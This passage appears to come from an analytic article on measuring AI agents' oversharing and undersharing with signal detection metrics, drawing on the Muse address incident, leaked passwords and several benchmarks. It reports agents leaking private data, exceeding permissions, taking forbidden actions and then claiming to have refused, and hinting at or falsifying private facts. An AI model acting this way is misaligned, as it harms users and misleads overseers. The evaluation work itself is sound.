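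An answer key that marked the pickup address as either protected or needed throughout a keyboard sale would be wrong, because the buyer needs it only when coming to collect the keyboard.

| Stage of the sale | What the buyer needs | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| First inquiry | Availability, condition and price | Protected |
| Bargaining | The rough area, to judge the journey | Protected |
| The seller has approved the price, time and place | Where to go | Needed |
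| The sale falls through before pickup | The news that it is off | Protected |

Of the five parameters of contextual integrity, only the transmission principle changes from row to row, because the address should be shared only if the seller has agreed to this visit. The agent should have disclosed the neighborhood at first, and the full address once Robb had approved the pickup.

The incident also involved undersharing, which got less attention. Muse didn't tell Robb that a buyer had made an offer and was coming that night, which he needed to know to approve the visit or stop it.

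Whether Muse broke its instructions is less clear. Arntz (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* that Robb had entered the address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. According to Bot Mutiny, he had chosen "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time", expecting Muse to still ask him before accepting an offer. Muse later wrote that it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to send the address. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but this one fits the other accounts.

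Asking the user about everything would have been a poor alternative. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives warn that people who must approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively. Asking just before the agent sends the address would avoid most of that burden, because the question would come up once per pickup instead of once per message.

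### Passwords in a code review

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file. It read all the computer's environment variables, the settings that programs take from the operating system, and exposed live passwords. The exposed secrets included production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system. The assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

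The developer needed to know that the file was missing and which settings the code needed from it. The assistant could have given the name of each setting without its value. A program needs the password to connect to a database, but a code review never needs it, so in this case the answer key stays the same throughout the task. The assistant also made the error more likely by collecting secrets it had no use for. A test that scores only the final message would miss that earlier step.

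### What incident records leave out

When an agent overshares, there is often someone who can complain. At least seven outlets reported on Robb's keyboard, including the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). If Muse had instead refused to give the address even after Robb approved the pickup, the buyer would probably have bought a keyboard from someone else, leaving Robb with an unsold keyboard and little reason to suspect his agent.

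This asymmetry can mislead a developer who adjusts an agent in response to complaints. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 leaks and 1,000 omissions a month, and people report one leak in 20 but only one omission in 1,000. The developer receives 50 complaints about leaks and one about an omission. A stricter criterion then halves the leaks and doubles the omissions. Complaints fall from 51 to 27, but total errors rise from 2,000 to 2,500. That could still be an improvement if leaks do much more harm, but the developer can't tell from the complaints whether they do.

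Many leaks go unreported. If an agent tells a receptionist about the user's job interview and the receptionist tells no one, the user never finds out. Incident records therefore probably overrepresent leaks that someone noticed, such as those that lead a stranger to the user's home.

Incident reports also don't establish how often an agent overshares. For Muse, that would require the number of conversations in which it had an address and should not yet have given it out. Bot Mutiny gives 3 million downloads for Muse, but most of those users may never have sold anything through it. After the failed sale, Robb told Muse to stop sharing his address and asked friends to test it, and it gave the address to five people. That is clearer evidence of oversharing than the original sale, because the instruction was explicit. But the leak rate in that test depends on how many friends asked, and would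 be much higher if five had asked than if fifty had.

Large counts have the same weakness. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak affecting more than 300 organizations. The problem is serious, but the count doesn't measure how often a coding agent with a private screenshot posts it publicly. Some counts don't measure disclosure judgments at all. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in one kind of local settings file that had ended up in public repositories. The coding tool had stored the secrets there as part of its record of what the user had approved, so the fault was in how the software saved its settings rather than in a decision to disclose them.

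One published comparison does have a denominator. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports a finding by the security company GitGuardian that code changes made with AI assistance exposed secrets at twice the rate of those made by human developers alone. The comparison ignores undersharing, which does little harm here because public code almost never needs to contain a live password. However, these are not leak rates as defined here, because they are based on the number of code changes rather than the number of secrets each group handled. If AI-assisted changes involve passwords more often, their rate would be higher even with equal judgment.

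### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a test's result determines who gets checked for the condition. If only patients with a positive scan have a biopsy, doctors find out how many positive scans were wrong but not how many tumors the scan missed. The same bias arises when a company reviews only the facts its agent disclosed. The company learns what share of those disclosures were wrong, but not how many needed facts the agent withheld.

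The Moltbook study faced a version of this problem with its classifier, and Luo and colleagues checked both posts that the classifier had passed and posts it had flagged. The last column of this table extrapolates their results to all the posts in each group.

| Classifier's verdict | Posts | Posts checked by people | Share that did disclose something | Estimated disclosing posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
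| Disclosure, high confidence | 6,220 | 376 | 88% | 5,480 |
| Disclosure, medium confidence | 3,381 | 224 | 59% | 1,990 |
| No disclosure | 33,480 | 361 | 1.7% | 560 |

The estimates add up to about 8,000 posts, or 18% of the total, compared with the published 14.0%. The high-confidence count therefore misses roughly a third of the disclosures, so it is conservative, as Luo and colleagues intended. The 1.7% that they call a false negative rate is the share of passed posts that contained a disclosure. A false negative rate is the number of missed disclosures divided by all disclosures, which is about 7% here if medium-confidence flags count as detections. The estimate of 560 missed disclosures is based on only six posts, so the true number could be from about 200 to 1,200.

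Checking the passed posts corrects the classifier's errors, but identifying what the agents knew and chose not to post requires a record of the information available to each agent.

### Estimating both rates from logs

Suppose a company that deploys an agent logs every fact the agent retrieved while preparing a message, and whether the message included it. Each entry covers one fact, one recipient and one moment, so a seller's address can be protected in one entry and needed in a later one. Last month's log has 100,000 entries. The agent shared the fact in 20,000 and withheld it in the other 80,000.

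The company draws 500 entries at random from each group. Reviewers see the task, the recipient and the fact, but not what the agent did. They decide whether the recipient should have received the fact. For simplicity, suppose every fact is either needed or protected.

| Agent's decision | Entries reviewed | Needed | Protected | Needed, scaled to the full log | Protected, scaled to the full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
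| Shared | 500 | 450 | 50 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Withheld | 500 | 25 | 475 | 4,000 | 76,000 |

Each reviewed entry stands for 40 entries in the shared group and 160 in the withheld group. The scaled counts give all three quantities:

Base rate p = (18,000 + 4,000) / 100,000 = 22%

Conveyance rate H = 18,000 / 22,000 = 82%

Leak rate F = 2,000 / 78,000 = 2.6%

The agent has a d′ of 2.86, and its criterion of 0.52 means it leans towards withholding. The base rate can then go into the formula for the best threshold.

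If the company had reviewed only the shared facts, it would know that 10% of disclosures were wrong, but it could not estimate H. H would be 100% if none of the withheld facts were needed and 53% if a fifth of them were.

Forgetting to scale the counts causes a subtler error. Without scaling, the 1,000 reviewed entries give a base rate of 48%, a conveyance rate of 95% and a leak rate of 9.5%. The d′ hardly changes, at 2.93, but the criterion becomes −0.16, which makes a reticent agent look slightly forthcoming. This happens because the sample contains far too many shared facts.

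Most of the uncertainty about H comes from the withheld group, where reviewers found only 25 needed facts. With sampling error in that group alone, H could be anywhere from about 76% to 87%. Reviewing more withheld facts would therefore improve the estimate most. The company could also look for conversations in which the recipient asked for a fact the agent already had, or in which the task failed. These should contain more omissions than average, but the company would have to group and scale them separately, or the estimate of H would be too low.

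The result also depends on which facts the log includes. Suppose the company also counted 900,000 irrelevant facts from emails the agent had opened. If reviewers marked them all as protected, the leak rate would fall from 2.6% to 0.2% and d′ would rise to about 3.8, even though the agent behaved the same way. The company should therefore set the rule for which facts to include before anyone sees the results. A log of retrieved facts also omits any needed fact that the agent never found, so H measures only the agent's decisions about the facts it retrieved.

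Fraudulent requests may be so rare that a random sample contains none, so they need a separate test. Reviewing logs also reduces users' privacy. A user who lets an agent read medical letters to book an appointment has not necessarily agreed to let the company's staff read them. The company could restrict the sample to users who have agreed to a review, but those users may care less about privacy than the rest.

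### Developers' own reporting

Meta's public response to the Muse incident shows why a developer's checks need the same care. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that David Singleton of Meta said the company had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Even if all those findings were right, they cover only cases in which a user noticed something and complained. They can be used to estimate how many complaints are justified, but not how often Muse overshares, and complaints about leaks provide no evidence about undersharing.

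A random sample of sales conversations could provide two more useful figures: the share of conversations in which Muse gave out the address before the seller had approved a visit, and the share of approved visits for which the buyer never received the address.

Meta would also have to say what counts as approval. If "Allow Always" covers every later visit, Muse's message to Robb's buyer was an appropriate disclosure, and the leak rate for such sellers would be close to zero by definition. If approval requires the seller to know about the particular buyer and visit, the same message was a leak.

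## Building a test that yields both measures

A test can use requests that make the agent weigh both the fact being disclosed and its recipient, and can repeat them under different instructions. A company's logs only show how its agent handles the requests that happen to arrive. Suppose a personnel office wants to test an agent that answers reference requests about the company's staff.

### Matched cases

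The tester writes files on 50 fictional employees. One of them has applied for a job elsewhere and for a mortgage, and has authorized the company to answer questions from both the prospective employer and the lender. The prospective employer needs to know how well the employee performs, and the lender needs to confirm the salary.

| | New employer | Mortgage lender |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance record** | Needed | Protected |
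| **Salary** | Protected | Needed |

FLIPACT crosses tools and situations in the same way. This design detects agents that consider only one of the two factors. An agent that always gives out salaries and never performance records makes one correct disclosure and one leak per file, as does an agent that tells lenders everything and employers nothing. For both agents, H and F are 50% and d′ is 0.

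The other files use different facts and recipients, because 50 copies of this one would test only one norm. For example, an insurer may need to know about an employee's sick leave to settle a claim, and a professional regulator may need a disciplinary finding. With four decisions per file, the test has 100 needed and 100 protected items.

Wang and Zhang (2026) built 1,026 matched pairs of stories from photographs for *MPCI-Bench*. Each pair has one story in which sharing the picture is appropriate and one in which it isn't, and they discarded both if either failed a quality check. The two kinds are therefore equal in number, so we can calculate H and F from the published precision and recall. When asked whether sharing was appropriate, GPT-4o approved 70% of the appropriate cases and 2% of the inappropriate ones, while InternVL3.5-14B approved 95% and 16%. Their accuracies were 84% and 90%,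 but d′ is 2.5 and 2.7, and c is 0.74 and −0.34. At a neutral criterion, both models would score about 90%, so most of the gap in accuracy comes from GPT-4o's bias against approving.

Matching fails if the wording gives the answer away, for instance if lenders always write formally when they ask for salaries and casually when they ask for anything else. To check for this, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* trained a simple word-based classifier on its questions, and the classifier did no better than chance on new situations and tools. The personnel office could train such a classifier on half of its files and test it on the other half.

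### Recording what the agent did

The tester first checks the agent's log to confirm that the fact appeared in something the agent opened, because agents differ in how thoroughly they look. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, likewise counts information that wrongly reached an agent's memory or context separately from information the agent disclosed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when a task turns out to be unsafe or impossible. When an agent could discover the problem only by using its tools, DeepSeek V3.2 did not encounter it in 20% of runs, while GPT-5.2 encountered it in every run. If the reference agent never opens the salary letter, the tester counts the omission in the expected cost but not in d′ or c.

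Next, the tester records sharing, withholding and asking the user as three outcomes. Suppose the agent found every fact and did the following:

| | Shares | Withholds | Asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 needed items | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 protected items | 6 | 80 | 14 |

If the tester counts questions as withholding, d′ is 2.2 and c is 0.44. If the tester drops them, d′ is 3.0 and c is about 0, but this overstates the agent's judgment because it leaves out the cases the agent found hard. It is cleaner to rerun the test with asking switched off. Suppose the agent then conveys 90% and leaks 10%, for a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. These are the figures to report for its judgment, and the table shows how it uses questions.

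The test also needs a separate label for silence. In AgentAbstain, agents that stopped without telling the user anything failed the case. Kimi K2.5 did this in 38% of the cases where it should have stopped. Its main score, the share of pairs in which it got both halves right, would rise from 34% to 58% if silent stops counted as successes. But when an agent stops silently, the lender gets no reply and the employee never learns why, so both are worse off than if the agent had declined openly.

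The test should record what the agent tried to send, regardless of what it said afterwards. Liu and colleagues found 115 runs in which an agent took the forbidden action and then told the user it had refused. In another case, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. A reference that bounces because of a mistyped address should likewise count as sent.

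It is fairly easy to tell whether a message discloses a salary, and harder to tell whether it discloses a spell of sick leave. Ebead and colleagues searched for the private value as text and had a language model read the conversation. A person decided when the two disagreed. YS and colleagues count an approximate figure or a paraphrase as disclosure, so "somewhere around fifty thousand" would be a leak.

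### Three ways to trace an ROC curve

One run gives one operating point. The first way to get more is Swets's rating method, in which the agent rates from 1 to 6 how appropriate it would be to give each fact to each recipient. Suppose the ratings fall as follows:

| Rating | Needed items | Protected items | H if the agent shared at this rating or above | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55 | 1 | 55% | 1% |
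| 5 | 20 | 3 | 75% | 4% |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 96% | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 99% | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 55 | 100% | 100% |

The first five rows are five points on the curve, and the area under the straight lines joining them is 0.95. The method assumes that the same evidence drives the ratings and the messages, and that assumption can be badly wrong. In Wang and Zhang's simulated workspace, GPT-4o approved about 10% of the inappropriate disclosures when asked about them, but leaked visual information in 90% of the inappropriate cases when it had to act. The tester can check the assumption by plotting the operating point from the agent's real messages. If that point lies well below the ratings curve, the curve describes only the agent's opinions.

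The second way is to run each case many times and score it by the share of runs in which the agent discloses the item. With 20 runs, the tester can set the cut-off anywhere from one disclosure to 20, each giving a point on the curve. This assumes that the randomness between runs reflects the agent's uncertainty about the item. An agent that does the same thing every time yields only one point, however unsure it may be. The curve also describes the result of a vote among 20 runs, which averages out lapses that a single run would make. In the earlier example of an agent with an unsteady criterion, a single run had a d′ of 1.41, but a vote over many runs would approach 2.0. The curve therefore shows what the agent could achieve if it were more consistent. The office will send only one reference, so the single-run figures show what to expect now.

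The third way is to tell the agent what each error costs and vary the numbers. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed this for factual questions. Most tests give a model nothing for admitting ignorance, so it does best by guessing. They would add an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, and explain that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). If q is the probability that the answer is right, then

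Expected score of answering = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold. The same formula applies to disclosure. If sharing a needed fact earns 1, omitting it earns 0, and leaking a fact loses R, the agent should share a fact when it is more than R/(1 + R) sure that the fact is needed. This is the threshold derived earlier, with R as the cost ratio. The tester would run all 50 files with R set to 1/3, 1, 3, 9 and 27.

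This works only if the agent takes the numbers into account. A later paper on the same proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested it on four frontier models with 4,326 factual questions. All four declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 their scores were negative, so they would have done better by never answering. This is tolerable for tracing a curve, because the tester needs several operating points but doesn't need each one to be optimal for its penalty. It does mean that telling a deployed agent "a leak counts nine times as much" won't reliably produce the behavior that suits that ratio.

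Some models hardly change their behavior when the confidence target changes. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier attempt to train models to adjust to the target and got nearly identical behavior at every target. The paper traces the failure to a step that divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the model's attempts at the same question. When only two outcomes occur among the attempts, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so the model never learns to take it into account. Without that step, and with some changes to keep training stable, a small model declined 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

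The method also assumes that the instruction moves only the criterion. The evidence is mixed. In *Represented but misread*, where models judged whether an AI had written a text, telling the models that 80% of the texts came from an AI, instead of 20%, shifted the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both settings. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Liu and colleagues added a mild and then a strong clause about restraint to three models' instructions. Counting action as the positive response, Claude Opus 4.7 behaved almost exactly as the theory requires:

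| Claude Opus 4.7 | Acts when it should | Acts when it shouldn't | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added clause | 81% | 20% | 1.73 | −0.01 |
| Mild clause | 71% | 11% | 1.79 | 0.34 |
| Strong clause | 59% | 6% | 1.77 | 0.65 |

The middle column of rates is calculated from the published d′ and c. The three points lie close to a line with a slope of 0.94 on the z scale, near the slope of 1 that equal variances would produce. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.72 and then 1.90, and a line through its points has a slope of about 0.5. A tester could easily mistake that slope for a sign of unequal variance when the clauses had actually improved the model's judgment. The researchers knew the benchmark's categories when they wrote the strong clause, so it explained what to look for as well as urging care. In a disclosure test, only the number in the instruction should therefore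 change between runs, and the instruction should give no hints about which facts are private.

### How large the test must be

If the items are independent, the standard error of d′ is approximately

SE(d′) = √( H(1 − H) / [N_needed × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N_protected × φ(z(F))²] )

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. At rates of 90% and 10%, φ is 0.1755. With 100 items of each kind, both terms are 0.09/(100 × 0.0308) = 0.029, and the standard error is √0.058, or 0.24. The reference agent's d′ of 2.56 thus has a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 3.0. The standard error of c is half as large, at 0.12.

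A comparison between two agents combines the errors in both scores. If the agents take separate tests of this size, their d′ values must differ by about 0.67 before the gap exceeds its margin of error. That gap is large in practice, since at a leak rate of 10%, an agent with a d′ of 2.56 conveys 90% of needed items, and one with a d′ of 1.89 conveys 73%. For an observed gap of 0.3 to exceed its margin of error, the office would need about 500 items of each kind. It would need about 1,000 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Giving both agents the same files makes the comparison more precise, because a file that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

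These figures assume that the items are independent, but in the reference test they aren't. Each employee's file contains two needed items, and an agent that misreads the file, say by overlooking the signed authorization, may withhold both. If the agent always discloses or withholds both needed items together, and does the same with the protected pair, 100 items carry only as much information as 50, and the standard error rises to as much as 0.34. Repeating the test makes it easier to wrongly assume independence. Ten runs give 1,000 decisions on needed items, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.08, but those decisions still come from only 50 files, and the next 50 employees may be different.

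The remedy is to resample whole files. The tester draws 50 files at random from the 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn file keeps all its items and runs. The tester then pools the counts, applies the log-linear correction, and calculates d′ and c. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a study of whether models recognize a name in different alphabets, resamples this way because several of its prompts come from the same item.

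Resampling files also accounts for correlation between the two kinds of error. If an agent is unusually open in some files, both its hits and its leaks increase in those files. These increases partly cancel in d′ but add up in c, so treating items as independent could make the interval for d′ too wide and the interval for c too narrow.

### What to publish

The office should report the counts first, because readers can calculate the other measures from them. With asking switched off, the reference agent's counts are 90 hits, 10 misses, 10 false alarms and 90 correct rejections. The office should also report the counts with asking switched on, the number of facts the agent never found, the full instructions, and the software in which the agent ran. The software can matter as much as the model. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own agent software to OpenClaw, it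 stopped correctly 13 percentage points more often and completed legitimate tasks 7 points less often.

The table then gives d′ and c, with their intervals, for each recipient and each type of data. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which tests whether models give way when users push back, has a similar table that shows why both measures are needed. When users claimed authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way to 56% of those who were right and 5% of those who were wrong. When users simply persisted, the figures were 83% and 21%. Its d′ was 1.72 in both cases, with intervals of roughly 1.4 to 2.1, so it distinguished users who were right from those who were wrong equally well. Its c fell from 0.73 to −0.07 because persistence made it more likely to give way to both groups.

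Breaking down the results requires a larger test than calculating the overall figure. Splitting 100 items of each kind evenly among four recipients leaves 25 of each kind per recipient and doubles the standard error to 0.48.

Finally, the office should publish expected cost for a range of cost ratios and base rates, along with the cost of disclosing nothing. With an omission counted as 1, the reference agent's costs per item are as follows:

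| Cost ratio | One in ten needed | Half needed | Nine in ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1.81 | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| Always withholds, at any ratio | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A company whose agent mostly handles proper requests from lenders could use this agent even at a ratio of 20, but one that gets mainly fishing inquiries would do better to send nothing until the developer moves the criterion. A single ratio may also be too crude when some data are more sensitive than others. *GapLeak* (2026), a test of web agents, publishes a severity weight from 1 to 5 for each category of disclosure, so a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate.

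### How developers could game each number

The leak rate is the easiest measure to improve without improving the agent. An agent can lower it by staying silent, but that also lowers the conveyance rate, so the problem is easy to spot. Hints that reveal a private fact without stating it are harder to catch. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) compares pairs of shopping tasks that differ only in the user's private details. In one task, the user had mentioned a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told a store that its customer "is going through a personal transition". Even in conversations that a judge model had passed as clean, an observer model could tell which version of the user the agent was serving with an advantage of 0.23, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. With a privacy instruction, the advantage rose to 0.29. The reference test can use the same method. The tester changes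 only the sick leave in a file, has the agent write to the new employer from each version, and checks whether a reader can match the letters to the files.

False statements can also pass for discretion. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, scored eight versions of medical case descriptions by how well each hid the patient's sex. One version replaced the words that revealed it with their opposites. That version ranked first on a score that counts only how much a text raises a model's confidence in the truth, but sixth on a measure that ignores the direction of the error. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. An agent that gives every new employer a salary 10% too low would likewise leak nothing by a simple count. Testers should record false statements as a separate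 outcome.

Developers can raise H by choosing needed items that no agent would miss, such as the employee's name, and raise d′ by adding protected items that no agent would share. Dropping disputed items or pooling recipients with very different base rates can also inflate the scores. So can a generous rule for excluding facts that the agent "never found", because it removes the failures of an agent that searches badly. Someone other than the developer should write the files, set the exclusion rule before the test, and publish how many items the rule removed.

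A developer can also manipulate the criterion, because a sentence in the instructions can put it almost anywhere. The developer could run the test with cautious instructions and ship the product with permissive ones. Publishing the instructions deters this only if buyers can confirm that the product uses them. An agent can also avoid both kinds of error by asking about everything, so each question must carry a penalty. If that penalty is a quarter of the penalty for an omission and the user always answers correctly, asking about some items lowers the reference agent's expected penalty at a ratio of 5 from 0.30 to 0.22 per item, compared with 0.25 for an agent that always asks.

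A published test loses value once developers can train on it. Liu and colleagues generate their cases automatically so that they can replace them. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated 94% to 98% of them well designed. The personnel office could publish ten files as examples and keep the other 40 for testing.

### When buyers and regulators want one figure

Reporting six or seven numbers for each agent has drawbacks. A buyer comparing a dozen agents can't study a dozen sets of tables, a regulator may need a line between passing and failing, and every seller can advertise whichever number looks best. But replacing the profile with a leak rate or an accuracy score would again hide the tradeoff between oversharing and undersharing.

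A better single figure is a cost-weighted score whose cost ratio and base rate are fixed and published before any agent takes the test, as NIST does for speaker verification. Suppose an industry body sets a cost ratio of 5 and an even mix of the two kinds of item for job references. The agent's expected cost is 0.30, and an agent that never discloses anything has an expected cost of 0.50. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalized score of 0.60, where lower is better and constant silence scores 1. With only 100 items of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 even before allowing for clustering, so a pass mark of 0.7 would be meaningless without a larger test.

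The penalties for oversharing and undersharing should be fixed beforehand, because choosing them afterwards can decide which model wins. In the CI-Work figures, four different models had the lowest penalty at different ratios. Kalai and colleagues argue that an explicit threshold makes grading objective even if the threshold itself is somewhat arbitrary. They would also state the threshold to the model. This is a drawback for a disclosure test because, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges, users rarely state one in practice. The official score should therefore come from runs with the agent's ordinary instructions, and the penalties should be stated to the agent only in runs used to trace the curve.

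The employees named in the references bear most of the harm from a leak, so buyers choosing the ratio alone would probably set it too low. Employees should have a say in it, and the body could publish a second score at a higher ratio for health data.
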